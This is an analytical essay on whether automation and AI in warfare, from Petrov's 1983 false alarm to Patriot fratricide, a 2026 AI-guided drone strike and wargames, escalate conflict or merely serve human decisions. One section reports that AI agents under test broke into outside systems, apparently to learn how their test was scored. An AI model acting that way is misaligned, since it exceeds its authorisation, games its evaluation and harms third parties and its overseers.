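Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in a bunker outside Moscow, monitoring the computers that searched satellite data for signs of an American missile launch. The Soviet Union had rushed the system into service months earlier, and its leaders believed the United States was preparing a nuclear attack. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, a siren sounded and the word "launch" appeared on the screen, with the warning rated highly reliable. Petrov knew the system had glitches,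 and he telephoned the duty officer to report a false alarm.

More warnings followed until the screen showed five missiles. Technicians in the computer room told Petrov by phone they could not find any missiles by radar or telescope. He also doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles when it had thousands. He again reported a false alarm, and the duty officer passed his judgement up the chain of command without asking him to explain it. The satellites had registered sunlight on the tops of clouds as missile launches.

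Arab News credits Petrov with preventing a nuclear strike. That may be true, but he did not have the power to launch one. If he had confirmed the attack, his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond, and they might have asked why the radars showed nothing. Petrov made a more modest claim, telling the BBC that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack, and that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night".

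The United States had a similar scare on 9 November 1979. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training simulation had got into the live system. Fighter aircraft had already taken off by the time officers checked with the satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alert. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would not have helped them, because the simulated attack was as large as a real one might have been, so they needed a second source of information and the time to consult it.

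Both camps can cite these cases, because in each one a machine made an error and people kept it from starting a war. A defender of the human-causes view can say that the machines had no power to start a war and that the people in charge used their judgement. She can add that the danger came from the rivalry. If a French satellite had mistaken sunlight for a British launch that night, the French would have treated it as a technical fault, because they had no reason to expect a British attack.

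Supporters of the escalation view can reply that the rivalry was much the same the day before the false alarm and the day after. The rivalry explains why a false alarm was dangerous in 1983, but not why the danger rose so sharply on one night. They can add that the outcome depended heavily on circumstances. Petrov distrusted his equipment, had a few minutes to think, and could ask people who were using different instruments. A more trusting officer with less time might have passed the warning on.

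Better machines might make fewer such mistakes. Some of the experts RAND consulted for the study behind the World Economic Forum's article hoped that AI could one day become reliable enough to reduce the danger of nuclear war. But the researchers concluded that this was far off, and that the years before it would be especially dangerous. An officer who has seen a system make fewer mistakes also has less reason to doubt it when it is wrong.

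Such stories are weak evidence that people can be relied on to catch these errors, because an error that someone failed to catch might have started a war instead of becoming another near miss. Suppose there have been ten alarms this serious, and the people on duty had a 95% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching all ten would be about 60% (0.95^10), so a perfect run would be unsurprising even if one alarm in twenty led to disaster.

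### What eighty years can show

Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years without an accidental nuclear war. To see how reassuring this is, assume that the yearly risk is a constant p. The chance of avoiding such a war is then 1 − p for one year and (1 − p)⁸⁰ for 80 years.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without an accidental nuclear war | Chance of at least one in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
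| 0.1% | 92% | 1% |
| 1% | 45% | 10% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 31% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 65% |

A yearly risk of 10% is very hard to reconcile with 80 years without an accidental nuclear war. The usual 95% confidence test rules out any risk that would have given this record less than a 5% chance. The highest yearly risk that passes is 1 − 0.05^(1/80), or about 3.7%. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true figure could be close to zero. But the record is also compatible with nearly a one-in-three chance of an accidental nuclear war each decade.

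It is doubtful that the risk has stayed the same from year to year. Only the United States had nuclear weapons until 1949, but starting the count in that year raises the limit only to 3.8%. Later changes in arsenals, warning systems and relations between governments matter more, because they make a quiet year in the 1990s weak evidence about a tense one in the 2020s.

No nuclear crisis in those 80 years tested today's AI. If armed forces added AI to their warning systems, the count of years without an accidental nuclear war would have to start again. After three such years, the same calculation would rule out only yearly risks above about 63%.

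## Is a weapon that selects its own targets still only a tool?

The human-causes view also draws on an argument that doesn't depend on the historical record. It treats weapons as instruments, and it goes like this:

1. A weapon has no aims of its own.
2. People choose to build it and to use it.
3. Only those who have aims and make choices cause the result.
4. Therefore people, and never weapons, cause wars.

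The American National Rifle Association has a shorter version, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." In *On Guns and other Devices*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg uses the slogan to illustrate a common belief that technologies are neutral and merely serve our goals. He contrasts this with the view that technologies affect how people live, so a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them.

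People choose to build and use the weapons now in service. A rifle has no aims, though it is harder to say whether some recent AI systems do. The claim that only those with aims can cause anything is weaker, because an icy road has no aims and still causes crashes.

### Are tools neutral?

Philosophers have mostly argued about a related question, whether a tool can carry values or is good or bad only in its use. Joseph Pitt, an American philosopher, argued that technology is value-neutral in a 2014 chapter titled after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller reconstructs his argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*. If objects contained values in more than a trivial sense, we could find them by examining the objects. Pitt thinks we can't, and concludes that objects contain none. He defines a value as a preference that moves someone to act, so values belong to people.

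The most famous counterexample is in Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Winner claimed that Robert Moses, who planned New York's parkways, deliberately built the overpasses on Long Island too low for buses, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Pitt replies that a blueprint of an overpass would show the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed as numbers, and he sees no principled way to call one a value and the other a measurement.

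Historians dispute the story about Moses, but Miller thinks city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down, illustrate the same point. Under the test he proposes, an object embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to serve a purpose that reflects the value, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. An overpass that is low only because the county ran out of money would therefore embody no prejudice, even if it kept out the same buses.

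Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees that technology can carry values but finds Miller's objections to Pitt unconvincing. He argues that Pitt goes wrong earlier, by describing a bridge as if it were only bricks and measurements. Explaining what makes something a bridge or a bomb requires saying what it is for, and people can discover that by ordinary investigation. This partly answers Colin Gray's point about tanks, because someone who inspects a tank can tell that it was built for fighting, even if they can't tell what its owner's strategy is.

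Winner saw "an obvious wisdom" in the advice to look at the social system around a technology, because it corrects the idea that machines develop by themselves and then reshape society. But he thought some technologies require certain arrangements, whoever owns them. His example was the atom bomb, which is so dangerous that any owner, democratic or not, needs a strict chain of command to control it.

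The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued in *On Technical Mediation* (1994) that a person and a gun together make a new actor, whose aims may differ from those the person had before. He therefore blamed neither the gun alone nor the person alone. An angry man may set out only to hurt someone, and kill him because he has a gun in his hand. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds a similar view, and Miller tests it against experience. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat army job and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that he knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. Two such memories can't show how guns affect people in general, which researchers could learn only by comparing what people do with and without guns.

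Even a settled answer about values would leave the question of causes open. A river has no values and still floods towns.

### What counts as a cause

A common test for a cause is to imagine it absent, keep everything else the same as far as possible, and ask whether the result would still have happened. The American philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. Suppose a man shoots his neighbour in a quarrel over a fence. He would have stayed indoors if they hadn't quarrelled, and he would have thrown a punch if he hadn't had a gun, so the quarrel and the gun are both causes of the death.

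By this test almost everything has many causes, which here include the man's birth. People pick out the ones that matter for their purpose, so a prosecutor who talks about the man and a legislator drafting a gun law who talks about the gun can both be right.

The same reasoning applies to a risk. Suppose, with numbers far too high for real life, that two rival states are in a crisis on 10% of days, that a warning system gives a false alarm on 1% of days, and that war follows if and only if both happen on the same day. If crises and false alarms are unrelated, the risk of war is 0.1% a day. Diplomats who prevented half the crises would halve that risk, and so would engineers who prevented half the false alarms. The 0.1% can't be divided into a share due to the rivalry and a share due to the warning system, because removing either would bring the risk to zero.

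A defender of the human-causes view can reply, as Hans Morgenthau argued, that people deprived of their weapons will fight with their fists or find new weapons. This is a better argument than the claim that tools cause nothing. If an air force would have bombed the same bridge on the same night with a piloted aircraft, using a drone made no difference to whether the bridge fell. In this sense, AI causes an attack only if the attack would not have happened without it.

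But substitutes are rarely perfect. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher discusses the philosopher David Morrow's argument that technologies are sometimes not neutral because they change what people must risk or give up to pursue each option. A president who would not risk a pilot's life to photograph a missile base might well send a drone.

Weapons can also create motives. E-International Relations' *The Fetish of Force* argues against calling weapons tools, since missile strikes provoke cycles of retaliation and hammers do not. The essay overstates this, because victims usually retaliate against a government they blame for the strike, and many governments choose to hold back. Still, the desire for revenge may not have existed before the strike, so a list of everyone's motives at the start of the conflict would omit it.

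### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, shot down two allied jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It killed two British airmen in a Tornado and an American navy pilot in an F-18, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). The Patriot uses a much older kind of automation than today's AI, and investigators have had years to examine what went wrong.

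John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes the system in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where misidentifying a target was much less likely than in the crowded air over a battlefield.

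The Tornado was hit first, on 22 March. The Patriot's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command later blamed the aircraft's faulty transponder and said the Patriot crew had followed the rules.

Commanders then had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody had checked again and brought a launcher back to ready. Some days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker looked for a target, found no ballistic missile, and locked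 on to the F-18.

| Suppose that | Probable result |
|---|---|
| the United States had not invaded Iraq | No Patriot battery or F-18 would have been there |
| the radars had not interfered with one another | No false missile would have appeared, so the officer would have given no order |
| the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode | The launchers would have become ready but would not have fired without a further decision |
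| the officer had remembered which mode they were in | He would probably have checked the track before giving the order |

The table lists causes of the pilot's death, including a government's policy, a technical fault, a machine setting and a lapse of memory or knowledge. The officer wanted the crews to get ready, but the system treated readiness as permission to fire, so his aims explain his order but not the launch. If the aircraft had belonged to a neutral neighbour, that country's government would have had to decide whether to believe that nobody meant to shoot.

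The automation also did what the Army bought it for. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success", because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending and none caused damage or deaths. But it found that a largely automatic procedure, with operators trained to trust the software, was poorly suited to a war with about 41,000 allied flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board also criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the weak links between air-defence systems, and said investigators often lacked the data to determine exact causes.

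A defender of the human-causes view can trace the failures to people. The Army chose the automatic mode and shortened its crews' training, although Hawley had warned against relying on automation in a 1992 paper. One of the investigators told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". This is good evidence that people were responsible for the shootdowns, but it doesn't rule out the automatic mode as a cause too, since Hawley's warning was about that mode.

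### Who is responsible

Causing something is different from being responsible for it. Ice can cause a crash, but only a person can deserve blame for it, perhaps the driver who was speeding or the official who forgot to order salt. Responsibility depends on what someone knew, what they could have done and what their job required.

Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, told the UN Security Council that AI has no human conscience and cannot "be held accountable". Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, responded in The Conversation that this is true but superfluous, because no object has ever been accountable for anything. A landmine kills unsupervised, and nobody asks whether the mine was at fault. When an automated system wrongly billed Australian welfare recipients in the Robodebt scandal, the misconduct was the government's. People decide how to design,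 buy, test and deploy an AI weapon, so Assaad sees a chain of human responsibility with clear points where somebody could have intervened.

Her argument is convincing about blame, but it does not establish who deserves it. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F-18 case for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. If he is right, more of the responsibility belongs to senior officers, who were not at the launcher.

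The landmine also shows that a weapon can be part of the cause of a death even when people are responsible for it. A mine may kill a farmer twenty years after a peace treaty, when the army that laid it no longer exists and nobody wants to harm him. The mine was in his field because of the war, but the treaty could not protect him while its mechanism still worked.

Confusing cause with responsibility can excuse people in two ways. Heyndels warns that developers can call their products neutral to evade responsibility for the harm those products do. A general could also blame the algorithm for an attack he ordered. If we keep cause and responsibility separate, we can hold the general to account and still ask the developer to change the software.

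### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

A landmine does not move or distinguish a soldier from a cow, but newer weapons can do both to some degree. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. According to Meduza's summary of the report, *NYT* (2026), the newspaper relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage.

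They believe operators programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software would pick out an object it was trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. But the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building beside the station and exploded nearby, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

Several findings suggest that the drone was autonomous. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. One computer was unencrypted, and experts said it held pictures of the terrain and code showing what kinds of target the system had learned to attack.

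None of this proves that software chose the target on 6 July. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that a drone without an antenna could simply follow a programmed route. The case therefore depends heavily on the code, and the published description of the code comes from the Ukrainian side. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product, but photographs can't show what the software did. The reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the article. The accounts also differ on where the computers came from. Meduza writes that the unencrypted one was in the drone that struck the city, while The Insider writes of wreckage from other drones.

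The inference is still plausible. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian analysis of another Russian drone, the V2U, which also lacked the parts an operator would need to control it. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, had told Nover in an interview for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet in use on the Ukrainian battlefield. She now says that, if the findings hold up, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

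Rzeczpospolita quotes Colonel Serhiy Minaev, who commands the city's air defence, as saying that machines are making the decision to strike. It also quotes Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, who calls the drone a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. Both descriptions fit the investigators' account, in which people chose the city, the petrol station and the kind of object, and the software was to choose which object to hit and when to dive.

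On that account, the drone is both an autonomous weapon system and a tool of Russian policy. Russia's decision to attack the city was a cause of the three deaths. It is unknown whether autonomy was another. A pilot watching through a camera might have turned away on seeing the student, or might have steered around the building and killed more people. The strike is stronger evidence that a government will let software make the final choice. Experts were right to doubt this when the only evidence was a manufacturer's claim.

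Bächle and Bareis, in *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, argue that this kind of autonomy separates AI from earlier technologies, because machines can identify, track and attack an enemy without human involvement. Landmines complicate this argument, since they also kill with no operator present. The more important difference is how well the owner can predict what will trigger the weapon. A soldier who lays a mine knows that a footstep will set it off, but the owner of a drone with a trained network has to guess what the network will classify as a propane tank in bad light, on a street that was not in its training images.

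### When AI agents go beyond their task

The drone's software was at least looking for what its makers had told it to look for. In 2026 some AI agents, programs that choose their own steps in long tasks, acted on outside computer systems without authorisation. Agents that OpenAI was testing in July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that investigated, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same summer that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency.

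These agents were not weapons, and the incidents are weak evidence of how an army's systems would behave under its own controls. But the incidents do cast doubt on the premise that a tool has no aims. The agents may have had no real desires, only behaviour that training had produced. Even so, anyone trying to predict their next step would have done better to ask what they were trying to achieve than what OpenAI wanted, because OpenAI did not want an attack on Hugging Face.

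Assaad's argument about weapons applies here too. OpenAI and Anthropic are responsible for what happened because people built the agents, gave them the ability to attack computers, designed the tests and decided how well to isolate them. If a company calls its agents unpredictable, that is a reason to test them more carefully. The word "tool" is still useful if it reminds people of that responsibility, but it is misleading if it suggests that the owner must have known what the tool was doing. OpenAI says the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and that the company did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

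## Can automated forces escalate a conflict faster than people can stop it?

OpenAI needed about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, but no agents were retaliating during that time. In a flash war they would be retaliating, and a delay of a few minutes might be enough for a skirmish to become a war. The main precedent people cite is a stock-market crash.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

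On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager used a computer program to sell a large number of E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of big American companies. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

This rule is flawed because high trading volume doesn't mean that many people want to buy. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If a few firms then pass contracts back and forth among themselves until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no new buyer has appeared.

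Something similar happened that day. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, spent nine minutes buying the contracts that others were selling, then three minutes selling what they had bought. Their selling raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. Then, for about a minute and a half, they mostly traded with one another, because there were too few longer-term buyers. Between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m., longer-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The original seller accounted for about 35,000 of the sales.

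At 28 seconds past 2.45, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The selling eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, although the program kept selling until 2.51. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the market losses from the crash at about $1 trillion.

Using records of individual trades, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash by trading ahead of slower participants but did not cause it. In a later version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the most active of these traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. Their computers therefore didn't have to malfunction to make matters worse. They traded as they had on the previous three days, but this time a very large automated seller was also in the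 market.

### From the market to the battlefield

Scharre's military version starts with the competition for speed. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, he quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how America should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators, and their decisions are bad, but they're faster". Each side can test its own system, but not how it will interact with the enemy's, because the enemy keeps its software secret. The two systems therefore first interact in a real crisis, where each responds to the other's reactions and the fighting may escalate before any commander understands why.

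Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outruns human control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar", according to CNAS (2021). Scharre doesn't think armed forces are close to this on a large scale. He expects the change to take several decades, starting with the automated missile defences already on warships and ending with thousands of drones along a front, while commanders give general directions like a coach on the sidelines.

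The market is a good model of how automated forces can interact. In both settings, rivals write programs in secret, and a program that is sensible by itself can do harm in combination with others. But fighting is harder to stop than trading. All trading in the E-mini passes through one exchange, which can stop everyone at once, so no trader loses by stopping. No equivalent body can halt two opposing navies. An admiral can order his own fleet to cease fire, but the enemy may then hit his ships while they wait.

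The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that armed forces should nevertheless learn from the safeguards regulators adopted after the crash. Within weeks, the SEC, which regulates American stock markets, was working with exchanges on pauses for any share whose price moved too far. A navy could do something similar by itself, for example by programming its drones to stop after ten shots until an officer renewed their permission to fire. This would limit the navy's part in an escalation, but an enemy who knew about the limit could wait for the tenth shot and then attack. The pause would have to be much longer than the one in Chicago. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought five seconds might be too short even for markets if big news broke. A defence minister would need far longer to find out what had happened.

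In other respects, a battle is harder to escalate than a market crash. A sell order takes effect almost at once, while a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to reach a base 50 kilometres away. Weapons also run out. A flash war is therefore most plausible between forces already close together, or in cyberspace, where no weapons have to travel. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation that publishes security research, thinks defenders against cyberattacks will have to leave people out of some decisions because involving them would take too long.

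High speed doesn't always make escalation more likely. A ship's missile defence reacts within seconds, but if it works properly, it destroys only the incoming missile and kills nobody on the other side. It may prevent a war, since a government whose ship survives has less to avenge. The rapid targeting in the Iran campaign is not a flash war either, because one side can work through a list of targets quickly without the other side's machines responding.

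### How an exchange grows

If two automated forces take turns firing and each reply is 20% stronger than the last, the force used grows about sixfold after ten replies (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). If each reply is 20% weaker, it falls to about a tenth of its initial level (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11).

| Each reply compared with the last | Force after ten replies | Time taken at one reply an hour | Time taken at one reply every ten seconds |
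|---|---|---|---|
| 20% stronger | 6.2 times the first shot | 10 hours | 100 seconds |
| Equal | The same as the first shot | 10 hours | 100 seconds |
| 20% weaker | 0.11 times the first shot | 10 hours | 100 seconds |

The rule for replying determines whether the fighting grows or dies out, and the speed of the replies determines how long people have to stop it. Suppose two governments need five minutes to notice the exchange and agree to stop. If replies come once an hour, they can stop it before the first reply. If replies come every ten seconds, there will have been 30 by then, and the force used would in theory have grown more than 200-fold. No real military could sustain that growth, so the exchange would probably end when one side ran out of weapons.

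This example is a good argument for the human-causes view, because people write the rules. If both governments program their forces to answer each attack with a weaker one, fast machines will end the exchange sooner than slow ones. But each government sets the rule only for its own forces. If one side replies 50% more strongly and the other 20% less strongly, the force still grows by 20% over each pair of replies (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). For the exchange to die out, the second side would have to make each reply more than a third weaker than the attack it answers.

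An exchange can also escalate even if neither side programs its forces to escalate it. Suppose both sides set their forces to reply with 90% of the force they detect, but their sensors overestimate each attack by 30%. Each reply is then 17% stronger than the last (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17), and ten replies multiply the force nearly fivefold. Both governments intended restraint, so their motives would not explain the result. If the replies came an hour apart, someone would have time to compare the reports with the actual damage and correct the sensors.

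Restraint is also hard to write as a rule. Scharre points out that an officer can follow an order to defend himself but not start a war, even though nobody has told him exactly what that means. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), the defence researcher Burgess Laird describes what might happen without such judgement. One side reduces its attacks to show that it is ready to talk. The other side's weapons, programmed to exploit every tactical opening, respond to the lull by advancing. Laird thinks that slowing the fighting enough to allow diplomacy would not rule this out.

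Another of his scenarios has less to do with autonomy. NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences in Kaliningrad to help drive out an invasion force. Moscow relies on the same defences to protect its nuclear forces, and fears that an attack on its nuclear forces has begun. Crewed bombers hitting the same targets could cause the same inadvertent escalation. Autonomous weapons would add to the danger only if they made NATO more willing or more able to attack.

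### RAND's wargame

RAND explored some of these risks with a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report to which Laird contributed. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies had large numbers of AI-enabled weapons. One of RAND's main findings was that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, which directly supports the escalation view.

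The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the moves is less clear about the role of speed. China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, but the carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference. The United States and Japan then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, while China only watched.

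China next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, on its AI's instructions. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began a submarine campaign to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship was lost. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a Chinese submarine with its crew, which caused the first deaths of the game. After China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleet, the fleet withdrew and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

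The foundation says the game escalated mainly because the American side struggled to understand what China's AI was doing and because China believed that attacking uncrewed targets was a small step. Neither cause depends on machines acting faster than people. By the foundation's account, people also had chances to stop between moves, so the game is better evidence that autonomous weapons can confuse the people facing them than that a flash war is likely.

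In RAND's analysis, escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can hold back and the loss of a machine is easier to accept. It is most likely when machines make the decisions and people crew the ships. The United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one, but the safer arrangement left the two allies reacting to China's moves. A government that expected this might be reluctant to keep people in charge, which is the competitive pressure that worries Scharre.

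A single game can show that a sequence of events is possible, but not how often it would happen. Different players might have ignored the destroyer or left the submarine alone. Rivals have also misread blockades without AI, so determining how much of the escalation was due to AI would require a matching game in which the same crisis involved only crewed forces and human advisers.

### When the loss is a machine

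Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, designed a set of games that does include such a comparison. He started from two incidents in 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did nothing in public. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet with people aboard, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The incidents differed in other ways, so they can't show that the crew made the difference.

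In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response to a crisis between two invented countries, the American ally Dakastan and its neighbour Katunia. Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a plane with a crew of four, all of whom had died. The rest of the scenario was the same for every team.

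| | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crewed aircraft (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended a recovery operation in Katunia | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Discussed the risk of unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

Teams that lost a drone joked about it and proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. One team concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator," though these teams also worried that ignoring the attack would invite more. An officer on one of the other teams said "the gloves are off", but those teams also chose their targets to limit casualties and avoid a larger war.

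Seven teams is a small sample, but the difference between those that lost a drone and those that lost a crewed aircraft is large. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be exactly the ones that lost a crewed aircraft is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft had been rescued, so the restraint doesn't depend only on whether somebody died.

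These results suggest that replacing people with machines does not always make a crisis more dangerous. They apply most directly to American officers advising on a first incident. Civilian leaders might worry more about public opinion, although President Trump also mentioned the lack of a crew when Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated attacks on drones could lead to stronger responses. That would fit the RAND game, in which the United States and Japan sank the submarine after losing several uncrewed systems.

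Restraint after each loss could also lead to more losses. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders might be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected little retaliation. Suppose, using invented figures, that shooting down a crewed aircraft has a 10% chance of starting a war and happens once a year, while shooting down a drone has a 2% chance but happens six times a year. The yearly risk is then about 11% with drones (1 − 0.98^6), slightly higher than with crewed aircraft. Whether drones make war less likely overall depends on how much more often governments send them or shoot them down than they do crewed aircraft.

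We can learn little about flash wars from this experiment. Pilots on the ground controlled the drones, and the teams responded to a written scenario, with no opponent who could reply. Lin-Greenberg studied what people do when they have time to discuss the loss of a drone, but in a flash war the machines would respond before people could have that discussion.

### How many minutes would a leader have?

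Fast conventional weapons could do the most harm by drawing nuclear weapons into a war. In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke define a global catastrophe as a disaster that kills at least a million people across several regions. They think swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause one in the near term, because they are still too expensive and hard to produce in the numbers required. They see much more potential for catastrophe where AI is used in or around nuclear forces.

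One concern is that leaders will have less time to judge a warning. The AI Frontiers commentator estimates that hypersonic boost-glide weapons cut this time from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. A rocket lifts these weapons to high speed, and they then glide and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere. He acknowledges that they are not much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but says leaders lose time because they detect the weapons later.

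Geometry provides a rough check on these figures. If a ballistic warhead and a glider both travel 10,000 kilometres at 6 kilometres a second, each takes about 28 minutes. A ground radar cannot detect objects below the horizon, so it picks up a high object much sooner than a low one. The table is based on a radar close to the target, a warhead that is 1,000 kilometres up when it comes into view, and a glider that stays at 50 kilometres.

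| | Ballistic warhead | Glider |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target when the radar can first see it | About 3,400 km | About 800 km |
| Time left at that point | About 9 minutes | About 2 minutes |
| Time left if a satellite detects the launch | Up to 28 minutes | Up to 28 minutes |

Radars placed far forward would add some minutes to both radar figures. The commentator's traditional window is therefore reasonable for a country whose satellites can detect the launch, and his single-digit figure is reasonable for a glider if the country relies on radar. But a rocket launches the glider, and satellites that detect the heat of a launch should detect that rocket like any other. A country with good satellites would still get an early warning, but it would lose most of the time in which radar could confirm that warning.

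This loss could be serious. Radar helped Petrov dismiss the false alarm of 1983. For ballistic missiles, an empty radar screen nine minutes before the predicted impact would have been good evidence of a false alarm. If he had been expecting gliders, it would have been weak evidence until the last two minutes, and he would have had to decide whether to trust the satellites alone.

AI seems to be responsible for only a small part of this change. The commentator stresses the gliders' AI-assisted guidance, but he doesn't estimate how much warning a glider with older guidance would allow. In the calculation above, the lost time comes entirely from flying low, which a glider would do with or without AI. Russia announced in December 2019 that it had deployed its Avangard glider. In Laird's account, Russia would invest in hypersonic missiles ahead of AI-enabled autonomous weapons, where it lagged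 behind the United States and China. Warning times were also already short during the Cold War, when a missile fired from a submarine near an enemy's coast could arrive in roughly ten minutes.

Leaders probably make worse decisions when they have less time, whatever the reason. The AI Frontiers commentator notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in the first few days, before further discussion ruled them out. Scharre thinks AI could give leaders more time to think by helping analysts see what an adversary is doing and sort through warning data faster. This would help only if the analysis were reliable, because getting false alarms sooner would not improve decisions.

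The deadline also depends on what a government plans to do with a warning. Leaders have to decide before the missiles land only if they want to launch their own before losing them, a policy known as launch on warning. Scharre says the United States and Russia have both built forces that should be able to survive a first strike and retaliate, so in principle either could wait until it was certain of an attack. But he adds that a large first strike could still leave a country at a severe disadvantage, which gives its leaders a reason to launch before they are sure.

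## Do language models escalate more than people, and would anyone let them decide?

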